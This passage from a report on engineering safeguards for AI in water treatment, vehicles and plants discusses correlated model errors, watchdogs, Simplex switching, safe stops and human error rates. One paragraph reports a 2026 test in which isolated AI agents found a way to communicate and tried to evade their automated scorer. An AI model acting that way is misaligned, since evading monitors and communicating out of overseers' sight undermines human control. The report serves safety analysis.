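More recent models do not appear to make more independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., October 2026) reports how 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The researchers attribute the vote's shortfall to correlated errors, but weaker models probably also lowered its score, since the average model scored about 75%. The vote did beat that average. A few of the hardest questions also referred to documents the models were not given, so more diverse models would have failed them too.

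Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. It compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

None of these studies tested models that control pumps or reactors, so a β estimated from a law exam should not be used for chlorine dosing. Two dosing models trained on different towns' records might share fewer errors than language models do, or both might fail in a rare flood of a kind missing from both sets of records. But the studies consistently suggest that models share errors, so it is hard to justify treating a second model as independent without measuring how often the two fail together.

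### What backups share without anyone noticing

Buyers can't always see what two models share. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Anyone who had paid for both to get an independent check would have gained almost nothing from the second model.

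At the waterworks, two suppliers might have adapted the same upstream model or trained on the same public records. They might rent computers from the same cloud company, so one outage would disable both models. Both models might also rely on the same chlorine sensor. If that sensor reads too low, both raise the dose, and their agreement makes the wrong dose look well supported.

Shared physical conditions can be just as easy to overlook. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In a more ordinary case, the same technician installs the same faulty software update on both computers on the same night, and the spare then offers no protection against that fault.

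To find shared causes of failure, an assessor can trace each channel back from the pump and list its power supply, network, host, sensors, upstream model, training data, maintenance staff and update schedule. Anything on both lists is a possible shared cause. If a supplier will not reveal its upstream model, the assessor can reasonably assume that it is the same as the other channel's, in line with the FAA's rule on unproven independence.

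### When the switchover fails

A standby also depends on the switchover. A monitor has to notice the failure, and a switch has to disconnect the failed computer and connect the spare. If the main computer fails with probability p₁, the spare with probability p₂ and the switchover with probability s, and these failures are independent, dosing stops with probability

p₁ × (s + (1 − s) × p₂)

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.01 and s = 0.05, this is about 0.0006, six times the value with a perfect switchover. A spare that never failed would lower it only to 0.0005, so the works would gain more by spending its money on the switch.

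A switchover can leave neither computer in control of the pump, or leave both in control, so that they send conflicting dose commands. Control may also flip back and forth if the monitor's threshold is too sensitive. A switch that always disconnects the first computer before it connects the second prevents the conflict, but leaves neither in control for a short time. Even when the switch works, the spare may still be running last year's model, or its latest reading may be an hour old.

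The works can find many of these problems by rotating control between the computers every month and timing each change. This gives each computer regular use and tests the switch. A planned change does not test whether the monitor would notice a real failure, so the works also needs to cause a failure occasionally.

### More parts, more failures

Added parts can themselves fail. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even reduce a system's overall reliability because it increases the number of components. For example, if three computers are each wrong once in 100 demands, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. A voter that breaks once in 1,000 demands raises the total to about 13 in 10,000 and causes most of the failures. Three computers also need about three times as many repairs as one, and someone may unplug the wrong machine during any repair.

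The sociologist Charles Perrow, author of *Normal Accidents*, took the objection further. He argued that redundant safety devices make a system more complex and therefore more prone to accidents. They can also lead workers to shirk responsibility and managers to push production harder. At the waterworks, an operator who knows that a second model checks every dose may stop checking the doses, and the manager may decide that a smaller storage tank is enough.

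These are good reasons to weigh the drawbacks of a backup, but not to reject redundancy in general. Even with the imperfect voter, the three computers fail about one-eighth as often as one. The objection is strongest when the added part is as complicated as the parts it supervises, as when a language model chooses between the answers of other language models. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. A voter that only compares three numbers avoids that problem.

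### When a different backup earns credit

Knight and Leveson still saw value in diversity, but doubted that leaving it to chance would be enough. They pointed out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them. By that standard, a rule-based controller is often a better backup for an AI model than a second AI model, because its designers can give it a separate sensor and computer, and it does not learn from the same records. But it is not completely independent of the model. If the works has specified the wrong chlorine target, both will follow it.

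The works can still give a second model credit if it measures how often the two models fail together. Suppose engineers replay 10,000 recorded and simulated situations, and the main model and the backup each choose a bad dose in 100 of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about one situation. If both are wrong in 40, the backup fails in 40% of the situations where the main model fails. Assuming that a monitor catches every error of the main model, the backup reduces bad doses from 1 in 100 to 1 in 250, so it gets credit for a factor of 2.5 instead of the factor of 100 that independence would imply.

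Even if the replay shows no joint failures, the works cannot claim that they never happen. With only 100 failures of the main model in the replay, the backup's true failure rate in those situations could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That supports a factor of about 33, provided that the replay includes enough floods, sensor faults and other rare conditions. A replay of ordinary days would probably make the pair look more reliable than it is, because failures coincided much more often on edge cases in the study by Nogueira and colleagues.

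Diversity also helps detect errors, even where it is too weak to correct them. Knight and Leveson describe the control system for the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, in which two different programs run on separate processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a preset delay, and the crew can continue and land safely with backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs' outputs differed. Comparing outputs in this way does not require identifying which program is right, and it misses an error only when both programs are wrong in much the same way.

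The waterworks could similarly compare the two models' doses and hand control to the rule-based controller when the doses differ too much. Some handovers would be unnecessary, and the comparison would miss cases where both models make the same mistake. Judging by the language model studies, these could be a large share of the cases where both are wrong.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability levels that life-critical systems demand, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it either. A waterworks can collect enough joint failures to support a factor of 2.5, and perhaps 30. But if a supplier multiplies two small probabilities and claims one failure in a billion, no realistic amount of testing could confirm that.

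## Automatic monitors, watchdogs and safe states

At the waterworks, the hardware watchdog detects a hung computer. Its timer chip counts down from 90 seconds. The model's program sends a signal after each dose, once a minute, that restarts the count. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero and the chip stops the pumps.

### Watchdog timers

The Clementine spacecraft's processor had a watchdog, but the project left it unused over the lead software designer's objections, according to *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011). In May 1994 the processor apparently hung with one or more thrusters firing. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes, to no effect. A hardware reset then worked, but the fuel was almost gone, and the spacecraft never reached its target asteroid. The designers had set a time limit for the thrusters, but it was part of the same software and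 hung with it. The software team later wished they had used the watchdog, though they noted that a simple one might have missed this failure.

A watchdog should share as little as possible with the program it checks. Ganssle wants it to have its own clock, since the processor's clock can fail, and settings that the program cannot change. He also wants it to reset every connected device, because crashed code may have left them in a strange state. In one factory gauge that measured steel with gamma rays, the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter after a crash, but the crashed code kept running and caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while an executive had his head in the path of the beam.

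Crashed code can keep sending the "healthy" signal by accident, so the watchdog misses the crash. A windowed watchdog makes this less likely by accepting the signal only during a set period, such as 50 to 70 seconds after the previous one. A signal that comes too early or too late trips the watchdog. Designers can also have each step of the program leave a marker, and allow the signal only if all the markers are there in the right order.

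Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* gives the highest rating each type can claim under IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. Under the standard, a low rating means detecting 60% of dangerous faults, a medium rating 90%, and a high rating 99%.

| Type of watchdog | What it detects | What it still misses | Highest rating |
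|---|---|---|---|
| Simple timer | A program that has stopped or is stuck in a loop | A program that runs too fast or skips steps | Low |
| Windowed timer | Also a program that runs too fast | Steps in the wrong order | Medium |
| Timer with a check on the order of steps | Also missing or misplaced steps | Wrong results from the right steps | High |

Some watchdogs also send the processor a number from which it must calculate the correct reply. A correct reply shows that the processor can still do arithmetic, but not that the model's doses are right. A model that triples the dose because it has misjudged the water finishes on time and in the right order, and its processor calculates every reply correctly. The "high" rating covers faults in how a program runs, so an assessor who applied it to the model's judgement would be crediting the watchdog with a check it doesn't perform.

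Watchdogs can also hide a fault by restarting the system so quickly that nobody notices the crash. Ganssle describes a product whose customers complained of slow responses. Its processor was crashing and restarting up to several thousand times a second. Ganssle recommends a visible sign of every reset, and Murphy and Barr (2001), in *Watchdog Timers*, suggest counting the resets and stopping after a fixed number, since broken hardware may never recover. The waterworks could allow the model's computer two restarts an hour and then keep the pumps off until an engineer has inspected the computer.

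### Limits, unfamiliar inputs and interlocks

A monitor has to examine the dose itself or the conditions that produced it to catch a wrong dose. The easiest method is to compare each output with fixed limits. Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety* has sample code in which a separate program, built with different software tools, reads each command before it reaches a pump. The program checks that the command is undamaged and in sequence, and has limits for the flow and its rate of change. Only this program can restart the watchdog, so the watchdog trips if the program hangs.

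Fixed limits are easy to test, but they must allow for the most extreme legitimate case. Suppose ordinary water needs 1 milligram of chlorine per litre and floodwater needs 4, so the waterworks sets its cap at 5. On an ordinary day, the model could give five times the right dose without exceeding the cap. A limit on the rate of change would catch a sudden jump but not a slow drift. Engineers could make the cap depend on the state of the water, but the more closely the cap follows the right dose, the more it becomes a second dosing model, with errors of its own.

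Another kind of monitor checks whether the current inputs resemble the training data. Checking each reading separately is not enough, because normal readings can form a combination that the model has never met. In this town, people use more water in warm weather, so flow and temperature usually rise together. If x₁ and x₂ are their distances from average, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them, a common measure of unfamiliarity, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

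d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, a day on which flow and temperature are both two standard deviations above average gives d² ≈ 4. If the temperature is just as high but the flow is two standard deviations below average, d² is 80. A monitor with a threshold of 20 would flag only the warm day with low flow, although neither reading is extreme by itself.

Such a flag means that the input is unlike the model's training data, but the dose may still be correct. The monitor can also miss a wrong dose, for example when a pollutant uses up chlorine without affecting the flow or temperature. For images and text, engineers often measure the distance from the training data using the neural network's own internal representation of the input, so the monitor depends partly on the network it is supposed to check.

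A second AI model can judge outputs that no formula can check, such as an AI agent's plans. In a consensus report on AI safety research drawn up in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to verify this oversight. They list methods for verifying it as a research priority, so an assessor should not expect a supplier to have solved the problem.

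Unlike faulty equipment, agents may also work against their monitors. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. Ganssle advises designers to assume that runaway code "runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity". This is sound advice for agents that can look for ways around a monitor, though it is an exaggeration for crashed firmware. A monitor that has caught every accidental error in a test may still miss a deliberate attempt to evade it.

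The works could also fit an interlock against a hazard that the dose limit does not cover. If the dosing pump ran while no water was flowing, concentrated chlorine would collect in the pipe. The works can prevent this with a switch that closes the pump's electrical circuit only while water is moving. Without flow, the pump has no power, whatever dose the model commands. A broken wire, the most likely fault in the interlock, also opens the circuit and stops the pump. A switch stuck closed is more dangerous because everything seems normal until the flow stops, so the works has to test for it.

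### The Simplex design

When the model is running but choosing bad doses, the old rule-based controller can take over only if an operator turns the key. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, makes this switch automatic. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. The decision module only has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe, which it can do without judging whether the complex controller's output is sensible.

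Suppose the water leaving the works must contain less than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Even at the highest dose the cap allows, the level can't rise by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre per minute. The decision module checks the level once a minute, and after a switch the old controller needs up to 4 minutes to stop the rise. Before it does so, the level could increase by

0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1.0

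The module therefore has to switch at 3.0. It can return control to the model at a lower level, perhaps 2.5, so that control does not flip back and forth. The works needs a similar calculation for the lower limit.

This argument for safety depends on the dose cap, the old controller, the analyser, the switch and the estimate of how fast chlorine can rise, all of which engineers can test. It does not depend on the quality of the model, so the works could retrain the model without redoing the calculation. But an analyser that reads too low would defeat the design. A cautious threshold also has a drawback, because if there is sometimes good reason to run at 3.2, the module will keep taking control away from the model.

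Simplex also needs a measurable boundary and a simple controller that can keep the system within it. Cars and chemical plants often have both. A chatbot usually has neither, because no instrument measures how close a conversation is to causing harm.

### Detection, false trips and time

A monitor's diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults it detects. Suppose a controller has 100 failures, of which 60 are harmless and 40 are dangerous. If the monitor detects 30 of the dangerous ones, its coverage is 75%. Suppliers may instead quote the safe failure fraction, which is the share of all failures that are either harmless or dangerous but detected. In this example it is 90%.

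The choice of measure matters because the standard ties the safety integrity level to the safe failure fraction. According to Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics*, raising the fraction from 60% to 99% in a part without redundancy raises the highest level that can be claimed from none to level 3. But if a part has 100 failures, 10 of them dangerous and undetected, adding 100 harmless failures raises its fraction from 90% to 95% without reducing the undetected dangerous failures. An assessor therefore learns more from the coverage and the number of undetected dangerous failures.

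Even coverage is hard to define for a learned model, because nobody can list all the ways a dosing model can be wrong, as engineers can for a relay. In practice, engineers can instead insert errors on purpose, such as frozen sensors, swapped records and bad doses from past versions, and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, its true coverage for errors of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%, but the test doesn't measure coverage for errors that nobody thought to insert.

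False trips can make a monitor useless even if it detects nearly every fault. The model sets 525,600 doses a year. If the monitor wrongly rejects one good dose in 10,000, it shuts down the waterworks about 53 times a year. If the model also sets 10 bad doses a year and the monitor catches 9, six out of every seven trips are false. Staff who have to restart the waterworks every week after a false trip will be tempted to disconnect the monitor, which reduces its coverage to zero, or to widen its limits.

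A common remedy is to trip only after several bad readings in a row, but this takes time. A safeguard works only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time the fault needs to cause harm

Suppose overdosed water takes 6 minutes to get from the outlet analyser to the first houses. The analyser takes 2 minutes to respond, waiting for three high readings a minute apart adds 2 minutes, and closing the valve and stopping the pumps takes half a minute. The total is 4.5 minutes, so the shutdown finishes before the overdosed water reaches the houses. Waiting for five readings would reduce false trips, but the total would rise to 6.5 minutes and the first houses would receive overdosed water.

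The same rule applies to watchdogs. In Compliance Magazine describes engineers who match the longest permitted gap between signals to the system's fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before the system becomes hazardous. But the gap needs to be shorter than that interval, because the reset and the valves also take time.

### Choosing a safe state

For a machine that has to stop once a monitor trips, IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of doing so:

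- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, and then cuts it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

Category 0 suits the chlorine pump, which stops pumping chlorine when it loses power. The large outlet pumps should instead slow down over about half a minute and then lose power, because abruptly stopping a long column of moving water sends a pressure surge through the pipe and may burst it. Category 2 suits a robot arm that must hold up a load, but a control fault could make the arm move again. The standard therefore allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

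Sometimes a degraded mode is safer than any stop. If the town's storage tank holds ten hours' supply, the outlet pumps can safely stay off for less than ten hours, because the taps and fire hydrants run dry once the tank is empty. During a major fire, the supply might last only two hours. The works therefore needs a way to resume dosing with the old controller before the tank is empty.

Perez points out that stopping can also injure people directly, as when an escalator makes an unwarranted emergency stop. He also finds that legal rules for stopping AI, including the EU AI Act's requirement for a halt in a safe state, rarely specify what counts as safe.

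Designers of automated vehicles call their safe state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates how safe this state is. The standard defines the term as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

Stopping a faulty car in a traffic lane avoids driving it further but exposes it to traffic from behind. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had five levels of response to malfunctions (Cruise, 2024). A car with a trivial fault finished its shift, and one with a tolerable fault completed its trip under stricter limits and went in for repair. With more serious faults, a car pulled over or slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If its main driving system failed completely, it stopped quickly in its lane. These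 levels ranked what the car could still do, so the response could still be unsafe in some surroundings.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. It should have stayed there, but a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

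The technical analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent attributes this movement to a wrong diagnosis. The collision software chose its response based partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it relied on had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view. The software therefore located her beside the car and recorded a side collision, so it chose a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a map error caused the software to treat the location as unacceptable, and the car drove on.

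Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the incident, so a watchdog would have had nothing to detect. Koopman treats this as a case of functional insufficiency, in which a system works as built but its design is inadequate for the situation. He advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Their account of the pull-over is unfavourable to Cruise, which makes it more credible. Exponent also concedes that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

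A monitor meant for another purpose ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. This mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car stopped at 8.8 seconds. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent calls this response an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that Cruise defined the state as a gradual stop, which fits the three seconds it took. The safeguard failed the timing rule because it took about seven seconds from the start of the pull-over to stop the car, and the pedestrian was being harmed from the first moment.

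The rule also helps with a dispute about the first impact. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable, while Koopman stresses that the car had enough time to stop. Both rely on the same calculation, in which the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. It requested braking only 0.25 seconds before. The pedestrian landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, so Koopman is right that the car could physically have avoided her, but it would have had to react instantly or slow down earlier, when the other vehicle hit her in plain view of its cameras.

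Pulling over made sense as a way to avoid blocking traffic. Stranded robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that the criticism influenced the design. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it. That requirement would be an interlock. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote staff. In this case they connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

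Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 units with the collision software and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles when the first one happened. The chance of at least one such collision by then would be about 40% if the true interval were 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were 100 million. The record therefore fits the 10-million-mile estimate better, although a single event isn't enough to establish the true interval. Cruise's remedy was a software update that, it said, would have kept the car stationary.

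Designers can reach the same answer without a perfect diagnosis by comparing the harm from each possible mistake. Let p be the chance that someone is trapped under the car, D the harm from dragging them, and B the harm from leaving the car in its lane when nobody is trapped. Pulling over is the better choice only if

p × D < (1 − p) × B

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only if p is below about 1 in 1,000. A figure that low would be hard to justify after a collision with something that might be a pedestrian, so the car should stay where it is. The answer changes with B. On a railway crossing, where a train might hit the stationary car, staying put could be more dangerous.

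## Stop buttons and human takeover

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, which is quick for people, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian. A stop button can also be pressed too late. First a signal has to appear, and somebody has to notice it, work out what is wrong and decide to act. Once the button is pressed, the action needs time to take effect. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses a similar breakdown in IDHEAS-ECA, its newer method for estimating human error, which divides an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Failure at any of these means the whole task fails, so an assessor has to examine each one.

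### A time budget for the operator

Suppose the computer controlling the chemical reactor hangs with the feed valve wide open, and the vessel will burst in ten minutes unless the feed stops. If we ignore the automatic temperature switch, the operator might respond as follows.

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature reaches the alarm limit and the alarm sounds | 2 | 2 |
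| The operator notices the alarm | 3 | 5 |
| The operator works out the cause and decides to stop the feed | 4 | 9 |
| The operator presses the button | 1 | 10 |
| The valve closes and the cooling catches up | 2 | 12 |

The operator presses the button at minute 10, just as the vessel bursts. The button does not count as a safeguard against this hazard, even though the operator made no mistake and the wiring works.

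With a slower feed, the vessel might take 30 minutes to burst. The response then has 18 minutes to spare and can earn some credit, but delays can use up that margin. If the operator is away taking a sample, noticing the alarm may take 20 minutes instead of 3, which raises the total response time to 29 minutes. If the plant's rules also require a supervisor's permission, a five-minute phone call raises the total to 34 minutes, and the vessel bursts before the response is complete.

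A slow warning can use up all the time available to intervene before anyone learns of the problem. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast the agents act, and conclude that delays can make otherwise valid interventions ineffective.

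Analysts for the NRC apply a similar test by comparing the time available with the time required. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, call the difference the time margin and distinguish five levels. They count permissions and discussions among colleagues as part of the time required. For the 12-minute response, the levels are:

| Level | Time margin | Time available |
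|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Negative | Less than 12 minutes |
| Barely adequate | Zero | 12 minutes |
| Nominal | Small | Slightly more than 12 minutes |
| Extra | Less than the time required | Up to about 24 minutes |
| Expansive | More than the time required | More than 24 minutes |

Thirty minutes would count as expansive on this scale, but diagnosis is rated better than nominal only if more than 30 minutes are available for it. The alarm delay, the button press and the closing valve take up 5 of the 30 minutes, which leaves the operator 25 for noticing, diagnosing and deciding, so the rating is nominal.

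The NRC's guidance on fires, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007), distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the available time, and reliable if crews can do so consistently. One successful drill shows that stopping the reactor is feasible, but showing that it is reliable takes drills with different crews, including the night shift.

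### Estimating human error with SPAR-H

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, turns such judgements into a probability. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) starts with a chance of 0.01 that a person misdiagnoses the situation and 0.001 that they get the action wrong. Diagnosis ranges from interpreting confusing readings to deciding to act. The figure for action comes from error rates for simple tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

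The analyst then multiplies each base value by eight factors. Each factor is 1 under normal conditions. For diagnosis, the other values are:

| Factor | Worse than normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate: 10 | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2 | None |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
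| Experience and training | Low: 10 | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Missing: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5 | Diagnostic: 0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: 5 | None |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 | Good: 0.8 |

The 2005 manual halves the error probability for procedures that help the crew diagnose the problem, while Whaley and colleagues describe a tenfold reduction that they say analysts should rarely claim. They also warn against counting one problem twice. If the operator is tense because of a short deadline, the deadline belongs under available time and should have little effect on the stress factor.

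Several bad conditions together can push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. With base value b and combined multiplier M, the method therefore uses

p = b × M / (b × (M − 1) + 1)

The chance of failing at diagnosis, action or both is then

p(diagnosis) + p(action) − p(diagnosis) × p(action)

For the reactor with thirty minutes available, this gives the following results.

| Situation | Diagnosis | Action | Whole response |
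|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| High stress, two alarms at once | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| The same, with an exhausted operator | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| High stress, two alarms, misleading screen | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

The same operator with the same button might fail in one of 90 demands or in two of three. The last row matters most for AI, because the operator's screen may show the same faulty reading that caused the model's error.

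The chance that two people in the control room both fail is higher than the square of these probabilities, because one person's judgement can depend on the other's. In the older handbook from which SPAR-H takes its treatment of dependence, a colleague who depends heavily on the first person's judgement fails with probability (1 + p) / 2 once that person has failed. With p = 0.011, that is about 0.51, so the colleague catches about half of the errors. According to Whaley and colleagues, dependence arises when people share a mistaken picture of the situation, and new information can break it. A supervisor who reads a separate thermometer is therefore a better check than one who watches the operator work.

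Very low estimates of human error deserve suspicion. Whaley and colleagues expect most error probabilities in an emergency to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001, and suggest never going below 0.00001. A man in his forties has roughly a one in a million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so a claim that he errs only once in a million demands hardly allows for even that risk. Having plenty of time does not guarantee success either. Operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes.

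The multipliers are also rough, and they describe trained nuclear crews, so applying them to a person supervising an AI model is an extrapolation. The multipliers can still show which improvement would help most, in this example a trustworthy screen.

### Why an alarm response usually earns a factor of ten

Chemical engineers often use layer of protection analysis, in which they list the independent safeguards against a hazard and credit each with reducing the risk by some factor, usually a power of ten. Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) notes that the field's two standard books, from 2001 and 2015, both allow a human response as one layer. Neither book explains how to decide when to use one, and many companies are prejudiced against doing so.

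Some analysts give an alarm response no credit for reducing risk, while others claim a reduction of more than a factor of ten, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*. The usual compromise is a factor of ten, which matches HSE's typical figure of one operator failure in 10 demands. Even this factor needs justification. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that checks for it using the required response time, the time to decide and the time to act.

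SPAR-H's 0.011 for normal conditions would suggest a factor of about 90, so ten may look too strict. But emergencies do not wait for normal conditions. If the operator is exhausted and under stress in a quarter of demands, the average probability of human failure is

0.75 × 0.011 + 0.25 × 0.18 ≈ 0.053

If the sensor and alarm also fail once in 50 demands, the whole response fails with probability

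1 − (0.947 × 0.98) ≈ 0.072

That is about 1 in 14, so a factor of ten is reasonable, though it is still a convention. A response that cannot finish in time deserves no credit.

The standards also discourage claims of greater risk reduction. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) points out that a plant's ordinary control system includes its operators' actions, and IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, allows that system a risk reduction factor of less than ten as a layer of protection. Above a factor of ten, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip. A plant that wants a factor of 50 from an alarm therefore has to do much of the work of building a trip, and may as well build one.

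### Stops that nobody used

Just before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

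Conditions for using the escalator's stop button were almost ideal, since the danger was visible, the button was close, and nobody needed permission to press it. Indifference only partly explains the failure, because some riders did try to help. They may not have thought of the button, and nobody had trained them or made them responsible for it. One case cannot show how often such buttons fail, and successful stops rarely make the news.

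Airline pilots are trained and responsible, but they often skip a required stop too. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high near the runway. Airline rules then require a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing and climb away for another attempt. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

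Most of these approaches end in a safe landing, so the 97% figure does not mean that pilots would fail to prevent 97% of crashes. A pilot who is slightly too fast may judge correctly that the runway is long enough, and go-arounds carry their own risks. But an assessor who assumed that pilots follow the written rule nine times in ten would be badly wrong, and crews learn from each safe landing that they can ignore the rule.

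Delay seems to make people less willing to turn back. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) compared flight paths with weather radar around Dallas and found that pilots were more likely to fly through a thunderstorm if they were over 15 minutes late or following another aircraft. The study cannot establish that lateness was the cause. Still, an operator at the reactor faces similar incentives. An operator who stops for a false alarm loses a batch and probably has to explain why. Neither happens if the operator waits the alarm out.

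Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he retained. This figure can't be read as a failure rate for stop procedures, since a system stopped before it does harm is unlikely to enter an incident database. His breakdown of what was missing in these cases is more useful. For informational, economic and social harms, someone usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority to do so. For physical harms and autonomous agents, the technical means were mostly missing.

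### Supervising a system that is usually right

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report (2019), the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before impact.

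Uber had disabled the automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on the operator to intervene. The software sounded its only alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react, so the operator had to watch the road continuously for something that rarely happened. Whaley and colleagues note that people typically get worse at continuous monitoring after about 30 minutes. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

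Attentive people also trust automation too much, a tendency known as automation bias. They may miss a problem because the system gives no warning, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on simulated flight tasks (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who worked without it.

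Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time and very experienced ones 45%. The radiologists were looking directly at the images, so more vigilance alone would not have fixed the problem.

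Too little trust in an AI system also causes problems. Herrmann warns that people who distrust a system waste effort checking it, and that the combined performance of person and system gets worse. Operators need to know when the system is reliable, which they can't learn from a general warning to be careful.

### The 737 MAX and the cost of a wrong assumption

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Each plane had two sensors to measure the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes the sensor in use gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

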